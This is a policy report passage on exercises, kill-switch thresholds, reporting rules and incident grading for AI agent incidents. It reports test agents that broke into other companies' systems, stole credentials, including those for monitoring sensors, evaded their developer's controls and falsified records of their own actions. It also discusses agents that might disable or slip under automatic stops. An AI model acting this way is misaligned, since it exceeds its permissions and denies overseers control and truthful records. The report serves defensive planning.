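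| 2 hours | 80 | 11 | 59% |
| 6 hours | 20 | 10 | 91% |
| 24 hours | 12 | 10 | 98% |

The right policy depends heavily on how fast the attack grows, which is what responders are least likely to know at the start. If the attack doubles every hour, a one-in-seven chance that the alarm is true is enough to justify the stop, but if it doubles every day, people have time to check the alarm first.

A company also has much less need for an automatic stop if it lets its night duty officer act. When the officer can act within 2 hours, waiting adds only about 29 affected systems at hourly doubling, so the automatic stop is worthwhile only if p exceeds 78 percent.

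If a monitoring tool raises 200 alarms a year and two of them are true, p is 1 percent, far below the 14 percent threshold, and an automatic stop would cause 198 expensive interruptions. But if the stop paused only one test run and cost $5,000, the threshold would fall to 0.8 percent, and the same alarms would justify an automatic stop. Making a stop narrower can be as useful as improving the alarm. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, similarly argues that companies should be able to revoke access to one system without touching the others, because shutting everything down to stop one agent can do more damage than the agent.

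The formula assumes that people who wait and check will find out the truth and act on it. On June 27, OpenAI's responders checked, correctly identified the source of the scanning, and let it continue. If checks often end like that, the loss from waiting is greater than L and the threshold should be lower.

The formula is also little help with the most drastic measures, because nobody can credibly estimate how much damage they would do. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for widespread shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm could have severe consequences. He allows an exception, with an extreme threshold, for incidents in which people can no longer carry out containment themselves.

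### Attacks at machine speed

AI TTX 2.0, the US Army's April 2026 meeting with technology executives, was set in a fictional 2027 in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had escalated into cyberwar against US military networks. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the organizers ran it as a free-form seminar. Participants therefore did not have to make decisions quickly, even though the exercise's premise was that people would be too slow.

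The discussion still changed what the Army was working on. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points, none of them a product. The biggest was that the Army must decide how much risk to accept from autonomous AI agents, and his staff is now drafting a "risk acceptance continuum". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, suggested that the appetite for risk might be greater in a conflict than in peacetime. The formula supports this suggestion, since a war probably raises both the chance that an alarm is true and the harm caused by delay.

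A seminar is a reasonable place to start on a policy for how freely defensive agents may act, but testing the policy would require an exercise run in real time. The exercise should include a defensive agent that disconnects the wrong network, because giving an agent more freedom to defend also gives it more freedom to overstep.

Ten years earlier, in August 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven computer systems attacked one another and repaired their own software on a closed network, with no human help during play. A system called Mayhem won. Installing a repair took a service offline for a round, so each system needed its own rule for when a repair was worth the interruption. This is the same trade-off as in the formula.

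DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, again used autonomous systems, this time to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The competitors did not attack each other. Neither contest provides much evidence about how people respond, since no player had to decide whether to trust a machine's judgment or explain an outage to a customer. An exercise could use such systems as automated defenders and study the people who supervise them.

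### Closing the market in Quantum Dawn

The finance industry has more practice with stops. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a US trade association, has run the Quantum Dawn exercises about every two years since 2011.

SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn 2* (2013) describes a July 2013 exercise that packed several trading days into six hours. The fictional attackers used stolen administrator accounts to start an automatic sell-off in certain stocks, then issued fraudulent press releases to make the fall in prices look justified. They also corrupted the code of a widely used financial application. The organizers designed the attacks so that the industry's Market Response Committee would have to decide to close the market by the end, and they wanted to see when it would do so. The committee did decide to close, and SIFMA recommended making the procedures for such decisions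 a permanent part of the industry's response.

Since the organizers wanted the market to close, they couldn't learn whether the committee would also close it needlessly. The exercise also squeezed several trading days into six hours, so the timing of the decision is weak evidence of how fast the committee would act in reality. The 2015 exercise partly addressed the first problem, with rolling attacks on stock exchanges that disrupted trading but did not force a close (SIFMA, 2026). An exercise for AI agent incidents should use both kinds of scenario and not tell players which one they are in.

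Quantum Dawn VIII, held from November 4 to 6, 2025, had about 1,000 participants and dealt more with disconnection. In the scenario, ransomware hit ACME Clearing, a fictional clearinghouse. Clearinghouses stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. ACME disconnected itself to stop the infection from spreading. The Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation, which runs much of the system for settling US securities trades, then cut ACME off from that system. SIFMA wants firms to practice isolating a supplier quickly, avoiding unnecessary disconnections, and reconnecting once they have evidence that it is safe.

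This part would need little change for an AI agent incident. A company that has blocked a developer's agents will eventually want to use them again, and someone has to decide what proof the developer must supply first. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until people have verified that the threat is gone, and players could use this as an intermediate step.

Quantum Dawn VIII also exposed delays in physical access, which no decision rule can remove. Only 35 percent of participants reported having emergency access credentials for essential staff. Even if an official has approved a shutdown in advance, the six hours may pass while the technician who has to carry it out is stuck at a police cordon.

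### Stops that go off by mistake or on purpose

Gruetzemacher compares automatic stops for AI with trading halts when share prices fall rapidly, disconnections that protect power grids, and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. These existing safeguards respond to measurable quantities such as a price or the grid's frequency. An AI agent incident has no such obvious measurement. Heavy scanning, for example, could signal an incident, but it is also normal during a hacking test.

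A better trigger would be an action that no legitimate user takes. For example, a company could plant a decoy password and stop any agent that tries to log in with it. False alarms would be rare, and the decoy might well have been set off by the agents in July, which collected and used passwords wherever they found them.

But an outsider who knew about the decoy could use it to shut down the company's agents. Every deliberate false alarm lowers p, and the company incurs C each time the attacker repeats the trick. US legislators have proposed several bills on emergency shutdowns, and in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns of disruption and economic harm if a switch is "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". The rule should therefore stop only the account that used the decoy, so that an outsider could interrupt one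 agent but not the whole company.

Gruetzemacher also wants automatic stops to fail safe, so that the systems disconnect if someone compromises the mechanism. This guards against an agent that disables the alarm, a real concern because agents stole credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors on July 19. But it also lets an attacker cause an outage just by damaging the mechanism.

Planners can rehearse this decision with one inject, a scripted event in which the automatic stop has fired, the logs show that someone tampered with it, and customers are calling. The players have to decide whether to override the stop, knowing that leaving it on would help an intruder who wants an outage and overriding it would help an agent that wants access.

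If an automatic stop fires too often, users will start working around it, the security company Check Point warns in the Finnish outlet ETN's article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. Check Point wants an immediate automatic stop when an outsider has hijacked an agent. When an agent is merely too persistent in pursuing its task, the company prefers to block the dangerous step and offer a safe alternative. Check Point, which has a commercial interest in this approach, reports that in its own laboratory tests it prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without any security mechanism. An exercise could give players ambiguous evidence about whether an agent has been hijacked or is merely too persistent, and see which response they choose.

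### Practicing rules and practicing decisions

For the first minutes of a fast incident, exercises should rehearse rules set in advance instead of decisions made during the event, because practice won't get a crisis committee together in 10 minutes on a Sunday night.

Someone still has to write the rule, and a tabletop exercise with the clock stopped is a good place to do it. Players can estimate C and L, argue about who would bear the consequences of a false alarm, and agree on what the duty officer may do alone. The calculation also helps them pin down their disagreements. For example, a test manager and a security chief who want different thresholds may find that they differ only over how fast an attack would spread.

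After that, the organization needs a drill to test whether the stop works. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organization orders agents to stop and checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access systems. The drills would also cover agents working as a team.

Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a test for internet providers. A test agent starts several harmless simulated changes, an employee withdraws its permission halfway through, and someone then checks independently whether queued changes and delegated tasks have also stopped. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives an example of why this check matters. If an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment.

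A functional exercise can then begin just after the automatic stop. The players decide whether the stop was justified, whether to extend it to other systems, and when to restart. They have more time to decide because the stop has slowed or ended the spread, so practicing at an ordinary pace is realistic.

Some exercises should leave the rule out or make it fail. Rules will not cover every kind of incident, and an agent that stays just below a rule's threshold will never trigger it. Players who have rehearsed only the rule may assume that nothing is wrong when it is not triggered.

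Exercises should also measure the delays that pre-authorization is supposed to remove. The CNA study describes asynchronous games, in which senior players join only briefly for updates while others keep playing. A company could similarly leave its executives at their ordinary jobs until someone reached them by phone, while technicians worked through the incident in real time. In the illustrative example, convening takes two hours, as long as deciding. A company that has held only tabletop exercises has probably never measured how long convening takes.

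## Reporting and information sharing between companies and governments

A company that cuts off a misbehaving agent protects only itself. Other companies may be facing copies of the same agent, and they won't know unless someone tells them. In the US, that warning often comes only after the first company notices something odd, consults its lawyers and reports to a government agency, which assesses the report and then warns others.

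Cyber Storm IX tested this reporting chain in April 2024. CISA based its findings on observers, questionnaires and debriefs but published hardly any counts, so the findings are better evidence of where reporting failed than of how often.

### From the first sign to a report

In the stock-ordering scenario, a supplier that notices strange logins might be able to explain them with one phone call to the grocery chain. But many players in Cyber Storm IX had trouble finding the right contact at another organization, so some of these calls never happened. Some organizations had no settled procedure telling even their own staff whom to contact, when, and what to share.

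Players said that executives and legal counsel restricted information sharing because admitting an incident can damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Consulting them also took time. Players also worried about sending incomplete or wrong information, and this worry would be worse in an AI agent incident. Hugging Face, for example, went public before it knew whose agents had attacked it.

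Players also told CISA that companies got no clear reward for reporting and faced no clear penalty for staying silent. Companies that hide incidents to avoid embarrassment would have good reason to say the same, but the players' account of the incentives is still believable.

Lawyers can also keep the results of an exercise inside the company. A law firm's article, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (Mondaq, 2026), advises companies to hold tabletop exercises under outside counsel, which helps keep the discussion confidential under attorney-client privilege. That makes sense for each company, but others can't learn from its mistakes. Planners of a shared exercise should include the lawyers as players and measure how long they take to approve a two-sentence report.

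### What happened to the reports

Several agencies wanted the same information. According to CISA, a state whose tax, health and transport departments were hit by one attack might have to report it to the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Transportation. Players wanted a single portal that would take a short first report and pass it on, with fuller reports to other agencies later.

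CISA also reports that organizations considered CISA the logical agency to run it. CISA has an interest in that answer, since its staff ran the exercise and wrote the report. But the complaint about duplicate reports is credible regardless, and AI developers will soon have more offices to report to.

Players who did report received no follow-up and did not know what the government would do with the information or what help they could expect. This may partly be an artifact of the exercise, because some agencies could not spare enough people to play. A real crisis could cause the same shortage, though, and a company that hears nothing has little reason to send a second report when it learns more. Players said that even a personal acknowledgment would encourage them to report sooner and in more detail.

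Apart from a few such as defense, the departments responsible for particular sectors lacked both the knowledge and the resources to coordinate a technical response. For example, the Department of Agriculture shares responsibility for food, but a grocery chain would probably get little help from it with an AI agent that had started using other people's passwords.

In an AI agent exercise, controllers should write the government's replies as carefully as the attack. They could answer some companies within an hour, send others a form letter, and ignore the rest. Evaluators could then compare how much each group reports on the second day.

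### Getting the warning out

Warnings often carry a label under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color codes for how widely recipients may share the information. In Cyber Storm IX, government and non-government players agreed that choosing a label took too long. Much of the information that officials treated as sensitive had come from public sources or private companies.

Sector information-sharing centers, known as ISACs, are supposed to speed up the exchange of threat information by collecting it from companies in one sector and distributing it to their members. ISACs told CISA that they sometimes received sensitive information from one member and shared it with the government, which then asked them not to share it with their other members. At other times the government sent them information without making clear what they could pass on.

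Limits on sharing classified or sensitive information were a problem before the exercise. In a 2023 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, 13 of 21 organizations named them as an obstacle. Players in the exercise recommended that the government send out technical details as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete report.

A useful warning about AI agents might contain nothing secret. In July, it could have read "AI agents are collecting login tokens from public datasets." That sentence names no victim and reveals no intelligence source, but companies that received it would know to look for and replace their own exposed tokens. An exercise could measure how long it takes to approve such a warning and deliver it to a company that has not yet been attacked.

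Countries shared even less with one another. Those in Cyber Storm IX told one another roughly what was happening but seldom shared technical details, because they considered much of what companies had told them too sensitive. It was also unclear which office inside CISA foreign partners should call. These gaps matter for AI agent incidents because the developer and the victim may be in different countries, as they were in the Medicare case. Australia learned of that breach directly from OpenAI, but a smaller country might not be told, or might not know whom to ask.

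When formal channels were slow or unclear, players turned to people they already knew. State officials preferred familiar staff at CISA's regional offices, and companies that knew their cloud provider's support staff found it easier to get help. This is a reason to hold exercises, since people meet there. But a planning group that has met five times in 16 months will cooperate better than strangers, so exercises overstate how well organizations would work together in a real incident. AI agent exercises should include at least one victim that missed the planning meetings and knows nobody at the developer.

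### What the cloud provider could not see

Many customers in Cyber Storm IX were surprised by how little their cloud provider could see. The provider runs the machines but deliberately designs its service so that it can't look into a customer's data or programs. During an incident, it has only a limited view of what the customer keeps there and what an intruder may have reached, so the customer has to detect the intrusion itself.

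Most participants had not studied their service agreements closely before the exercise, so they did not know how much help to expect or how long it would take to recover a locked account. Many also bought cloud services through a reseller and had no direct contact at the provider. Some providers had drawn criticism for selling basic security logs only in expensive packages. Customers who do not buy these packages are still responsible for detecting incidents but lack the records to do it.

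An AI agent adds another company to this arrangement. The developer trains the model, a cloud host may run it, and a user gives it work and access to accounts. When the agent runs on the developer's service, its instructions and commands pass through the developer's systems as readable text, so the developer can usually see more than a cloud host can. OpenAI could therefore find the Medicare breach in its own records.

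An AI developer can't always tell from an agent's commands whether its actions were authorized. If a stock-ordering agent logs in to a supplier's website, the command looks much the same whether the user supplied the password or the agent found it in an old file. Only the user knows what it authorized, and only the supplier knows whose account it is. The developer also sees less when a customer rents the model through a cloud host, and nothing when someone downloads it and runs it on their own machines.

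Records can go unread, as the long delay in the Medicare case showed. So users of AI agents are likely to be as surprised as the cloud customers were. Many will probably assume that the developer is watching, while the developer assumes that customers are watching their own accounts. Planners can test this with little effort by asking each party before the exercise to write down what the others can see, then comparing the answers with each party's logs.

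### CISA's two AI tabletops

CISA has twice brought AI companies together to rehearse sharing information, both times through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its program for planning and working with companies. The first tabletop exercise, on June 13, 2024, gathered more than 50 AI experts for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents.

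Players from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department joined companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Palantir in the exercise, according to CyberScoop (2024). Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. OpenAI and Australia's cyber agency therefore attended the same event two years before the Medicare breach. That contact could not have helped uncover the breach, because for weeks neither knew there was anything to discuss.

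CISA said only that the scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), Clayton Romans of the collaborative said that the scenario explored "threats we are seeing now" and how government and companies could share information about them. He also warned that hackers could use AI to speed up and scale their attacks. The exercise may not have covered an agent that exceeds its instructions without a hacker's involvement.

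The second tabletop took place in September 2024 at Scale AI's San Francisco headquarters, with a scenario set in the financial sector. No after-action report on either exercise seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell which handovers failed.

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It explains how AI developers and the companies that use their systems can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities with CISA, and how CISA will handle that information. It also includes checklists of what to send. Such checklists would have addressed some of the complaints from Cyber Storm IX, but because reporting is voluntary, the playbook does not give companies a reason to report.

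In August 2025, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* still listed only two exercises and a plan to put their lessons into a playbook. No third exercise appears to have followed. The series is worth reviving because it already includes the right companies and is cheap to run. The next scenario should involve an agent that has left one of the AI developers' test environments, and players should have to follow the playbook.

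### Legal protection for sharing

The playbook's assurances depend partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they voluntarily share signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. Congress wrote the law to expire in September 2025 and has since extended it, most recently to December 11, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), the annual defense bill that the House passed would keep the law in force through 2035, and 35 business associations want that provision in the final bill.

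Long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any such renewal include a provision on speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports. When the law was about to expire in 2025, CISA had no final plan for continuing its automated sharing of threat information, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

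If the law lapses, companies can still talk to each other, but their lawyers will have another reason to hesitate. It is also unclear how well the law applies to AI agents. The server name and stolen passwords that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared in July are ordinary signs of an attack. The agents' written reasoning, which explained their goals, is a harder case, and a developer might regard it as a trade secret. The House bill would define AI in the law, but that alone would not settle whether the law covers an agent's reasoning.

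### Who must report an AI incident

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require many US companies to report cyber incidents, but it is not yet in effect because CISA has not finished the rule that implements it. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and it was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits* (2026). CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations.

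California, New York and the EU have written rules specifically for AI developers. The two state laws cover developers of frontier models, which they define mainly by how much computing power was used to train them.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | In force in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | The organization that suffers a substantial incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | No |
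| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice | The developer of a model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 to 15 days for other harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |

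How these laws define an incident matters more than their reporting deadlines. California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce the deception. New York's amended law follows California's closely.

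CIRCIA also has a definition problem. The proposed rule covers an event that endangers information or a computer system "without lawful authority", according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A company whose own agent takes over one of its servers could argue that nobody broke the law.

Companies may have to file fewer duplicate reports. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Under the proposed rule, a company that has reported to another federal agency may not have to report again if that agency has a sharing agreement with CISA. Companies would still have to file the reports required by California, New York and the European Union.

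### The July break-in under these rules

Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's agents had broken in by July 13 at the latest, when it cut them off. If all four rules had been in force at the time of the break-in, and if Hugging Face was large enough for CIRCIA to cover it, the company would have had to report the intrusion to CISA by July 16, the same day it disclosed it publicly.

OpenAI's responders found the break-in on Artifactory on July 5. If that counted as a substantial incident, OpenAI's first deadline for reporting to CISA would have been July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that it didn't count, because the service was running again within a day and the culprits were its own test agents. Even a report might not have protected Hugging Face, since CISA would have had no particular reason to expect it to be the next target.

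If CISA had received both reports and both had named the Artifactory server, an analyst there could still have matched them on July 16, four days before the companies did.

In November 2026 CISA introduced a voluntary reporting form to make such links easier to find. According to MeriTalk, it covers malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, and uses standard terms for attackers' methods. A company with a misbehaving agent would have to classify the incident as hacking or an insider threat, and two companies reporting the same incident might choose differently. Planners could give CISA's analysts the two July reports mixed in with 50 unrelated ones and see whether anyone connects them.

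California's law probably required no report. Nobody died or was injured, so only the rule on deception could apply. The agents did evade OpenAI's controls, and some of them falsified records of their own actions, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report, 15 days after it connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been July 23. OpenAI publicly named its own models on July 21, before either deadline.

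The EU's code is a closer fit because it mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed it, and a five-day reporting period starting on July 20 would have ended on July 25. However, the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and it is debatable whether that includes a model still in internal testing.

Reporting deadlines would not have exposed the Medicare breach any sooner. They start when the responsible company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe it happened, and in June nobody met either condition.

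None of the four rules requires a developer whose agent attacks a company to notify that company. Developers report to an agency, which then has to find and warn the victims, and this was one of the weakest parts of Cyber Storm IX. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the table while its victim was searching for a criminal gang, unaware that an AI agent was responsible. Other laws and contracts may require direct notice, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on its own initiative.

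### Timing the whole chain

The FBI's new cyber strategy aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. In the 2026 FedScoop opinion article *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, Kathy Hsu asks how quickly the recipient can act on the warning. She wants agencies and companies to agree beforehand on what counts as success, since one team may be satisfied with an alert and another only with containment. She also wants them to repeat a test after fixing a weakness, because closing a repair ticket does not prove that the defense improved.

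For AI agent incidents, evaluators could measure the time from when the first player notices something odd to when a company outside the incident has received a warning and taken a useful step, such as replacing exposed passwords. They should also record the time of every handover, to show whether a delay came from the lawyers, the agency or the recipient.

Controllers could also send one of the FBI's warnings to the company whose agent is responsible. Its technicians would search for an intruder and find that the activity came from their own agent. They and the company's lawyers would then have to decide how soon to tell the FBI, which would be waiting for an answer.

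## Grading an incident and deciding who may shut systems down

Government agencies can't give every report the same attention, so they have to decide which incidents matter most. In 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,957 reports of cyberattacks and identified 430 incidents that needed its support, according to IT Brew (2025). US officials also consider an incident's grade when deciding how far up the government to take it.

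### How the US turns an incident into a number

CISA grades incidents with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS). Scorers answer questions in eight categories, which the security company LIFARS (2018) lists in a blog post. Each answer has a score and each category has a weight. The result is a weighted mean between 0 and 100, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. This number determines the incident's priority level, and the levels are color-coded from white for a negligible incident to black for an emergency.

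Suppose a CISA analyst had scored the Hugging Face break-in on July 16, the day the company disclosed it. The scores below are invented, and all eight categories have equal weight.

| Category | What the analyst might have known | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | The site still worked | 20 |
| Observed activity | The intruder had run commands and copied data | 80 |
| Location of observed activity | Production servers and internal clusters | 70 |
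| Actor characterization | Unknown | ? |
| Information impact | Some private data exposed | 60 |
| Recoverability | The company had already cut off access | 30 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Many developers rely on the site | 40 |
| Potential impact | Unknown | ? |

If the analyst counts the two unknowns as zero, the score is 300/8, or 37.5. If the analyst assumes the worst and gives both 100, it is 62.5. Averaging only the six known categories gives 50. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* counts an unanswered category as 0 and warns that the score will be inaccurate until the user answers all of them. CISA's internal settings differ from the public demo, so a real analyst may not have this problem. But in an AI agent incident some answers may be missing for a week, and reporting a range of 38 to 63 would be more honest than reporting a single number.

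Learning who was responsible would not determine the actor characterization score either. The agents in July had the skills of a strong hacking team but, as far as METR could tell, did not intend to harm Hugging Face. They would score high if the scorer looked at skill and low if the scorer looked at intent.

Britain also has a simpler scale, the CMC's, which ranks cyber events from 1 to 5 by the total loss and the number of organizations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations. These measures leave less room for argument, but no one can count the losses until they have happened. The Hugging Face break-in would probably rate low, because few organizations seem to have lost money.

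### Who takes charge of a serious incident

CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* define the top three levels. A High (orange) incident is likely to have a "demonstrable impact" on interests such as public safety or the economy, and a Severe (red) incident is likely to have a "significant" one. An Emergency (black) incident poses an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives.

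A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, sets a separate test for activating the federal government's special arrangements. According to FEMA's *Presidential Policy Directive (PPD) 41*, the directive defines a "significant cyber incident" as one likely to result in "demonstrable harm" to much the same interests. An incident that scores High should therefore normally pass this test too.

Once officials declare a significant incident, three agencies each lead one line of effort. CISA helps victims protect and restore their systems, the FBI investigates the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. CISA's (2024) draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan lists the victim's own response as a fourth line of effort.

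Two groups connect these efforts. The Cyber Response Group brings agencies together at the White House to discuss policy. Obama's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) made his cybersecurity coordinator chair of the group, which was to meet regularly and on request. A Unified Coordination Group forms for a particular incident and coordinates the agencies' work with companies and state governments, according to the Security Industry Association's *U.S. Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016).

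This arrangement assumes that the attacker and the helpers are different people. In an AI agent incident, the FBI might be investigating the same company whose engineers CISA needs for the cleanup. The Unified Coordination Group would have to decide whether that company gets a seat and, if so, which evidence its staff may see. An exercise could ask players to decide this on the first day.

### High or Severe in Cyber Storm IX

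Cyber Storm IX tested most of these steps. CISA convened a scoring cell, which rated the simulated attack High because of its complexity and its effects across the US and partner countries. Representatives of the agencies responsible for particular sectors agreed. CISA staff then briefed the Cyber Response Group, which recommended forming a Unified Coordination Group. But CISA reports that the Response Group thought the attack should realistically have been rated Severe because of its size.

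The disagreement did not change the outcome, since the Response Group recommended the next step anyway, but it points to a possible weakness in the scoring. None of the eight categories is simply the number of victims, so a moderate problem at 200 organizations might score little higher than the same problem at one. The score might also have been higher if the agencies that couldn't spare staff had taken part. CISA did not publish the score behind the grade, so outsiders can't tell how close it was to Severe.

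The exercise ended too soon to test the Unified Coordination Group in this way. Participants from government and industry wanted the Response Group to explain what the government would do after forming a coordination group. The draft plan will help only partly, because CISA stresses that it is not a "step-by-step instruction manual". The public comment period has closed, but CISA does not seem to have published a final version.

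### Grading an incident of unknown size

The eight categories poorly cover the most useful facts about an AI agent incident: whether anyone can stop the agents now, whether stolen passwords still work, and where else people are running the same model. On July 13, Hugging Face had cut the agents off and could reasonably have called its incident contained, but OpenAI's agents were still active, and six days later they broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems. An incident with little damage but nobody in control should get a higher grade than one with more damage in which all the agents have been switched off.

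The US system lets scorers treat connected incidents as one campaign, so they also need to decide what connects AI agent incidents. Grouping by message board would join the June takeover of Artifactory to the Hugging Face break-in. Grouping by developer would add the Medicare breach, in which an agent was doing unrelated research, and might exaggerate the danger. Grouping by model seems the most useful for responders, because the same model may misbehave in the same way elsewhere, but it requires information that only the developer has.

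Planners can rehearse grading without a large exercise. They could give five groups the evidence available on June 27, July 13 and July 20, with 30 minutes to score each batch. If the groups' scores for the same evidence differ by 30 points, CISA needs to rewrite the scoring guidance before anyone relies on it in a crisis. Scorers should also set a time for the next review, so that a low first grade does not stand unchecked for a week.

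### Emergency orders in GridEx

A high incident grade doesn't give anyone new powers. Under PPD-41, forming a Unified Coordination Group doesn't change agencies' legal authority. Coordination may be enough when everyone is willing to help, but a government may also need to order a private company to act.

The electricity industry practices this in an exercise called GridEx. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards, has run it about every two years since 2011. The eighth edition took place in November 2025, and NERC published its lessons in March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. In one part, Distributed Play, utilities rehearse their responses from their own workplaces. In the other, the executive tabletop, industry leaders and senior officials discuss decisions that a control room can't make alone.

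Under a 2015 law, the president can declare a grid security emergency, and the energy secretary can then order utilities to take steps that protect or restore the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. Executives at earlier GridEx exercises discussed how such orders would work.

Suppose the secretary wants to keep power flowing to a military base while much of a region is dark. The secretary can order it, but to write a useful order needs the utility to explain which lines feed the base, how much they can carry and which hospital would lose power as a result. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists recommendations from the 2025 exercise that address this kind of problem. NERC wants defense installations and industry to agree on what electricity the installations need. It also wants grid coordinators and industry leaders to be able to keep talking in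 a large emergency.

The secretary also has an older power, under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which the law firm Foley & Lardner calls an emergency backstop. Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* challenges a 2026 order concerning the grid operator for much of the Midwest. Even orders under a familiar power can be challenged, so an exercise that includes an order should also include a lawyer who tries to block it.

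GridEx is a good model for an AI exercise because it brings together the people who would sign an order and the people who would carry it out. Its main weakness is that it relies on existing law, and officials who tried the same exercise with AI developers would spend much of their time discovering which powers they lack.

### Cyber Europe and the 2025 blueprint

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has run the Cyber Europe exercises about every two years since 2010. The 2024 edition simulated attacks on the energy sector. National agencies do much of the work in these exercises, partly because national governments hold most of the powers needed in a crisis.

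In June 2025, EU governments adopted a blueprint for managing cyber crises. It assigns technical work to a network of national incident response teams and operational coordination to EU-CyCLONe, a network of national crisis managers. Political decisions go to ministers. The blueprint is a non-binding recommendation, so it gives no one the power to shut down a system.

EU cybersecurity law also has a simpler test for a major incident. An incident is large-scale if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two. Officials could apply this test faster than they could answer questions in eight categories. But it would miss an agent that had quietly entered a single ministry, because that country's government could probably handle the incident alone.

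An AI agent incident would also involve the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models but is outside the usual cyber network. National cyber agencies would handle the break-in. Cyber Europe could test the connection between the two by giving a national agency evidence that points to a particular model and measuring how long the agency takes to reach someone at the AI Office who can question the developer.

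### Who could order a model to stop

No US law seems to give an official a general power to make an AI developer switch off a model, though existing powers cover parts of the problem. Lawmakers have proposed bills on emergency shutdowns.

| Power | Who decides | What it allows | Problem in an AI agent incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid security emergency order | US energy secretary, after the president declares an emergency | Orders to protect or restore the power grid | The danger has to be to the grid, and for cyberattacks the law refers to a "malicious act" |
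| Emergency directive | US homeland security secretary, through CISA | Orders to civilian federal agencies about their own systems | It does not bind companies |
| Search warrant | A judge, at the FBI's request | Removal of harmful code from private computers | Investigators need evidence of a crime and have to know which computers |
| Wartime communications power | US president | Closure of communications facilities | It requires war or a threat of war, and no president has used it on the internet |
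| EU AI Act | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | It covers models on the EU market and suits a long investigation better than an emergency |

The words "malicious act" might cause trouble if an AI agent disrupted a power company's systems while trying to finish a legitimate task, because lawyers could dispute whether anyone had acted maliciously. GridEx planners could easily include this case in a scenario, since they would only have to change who or what was behind an attack they were already simulating.

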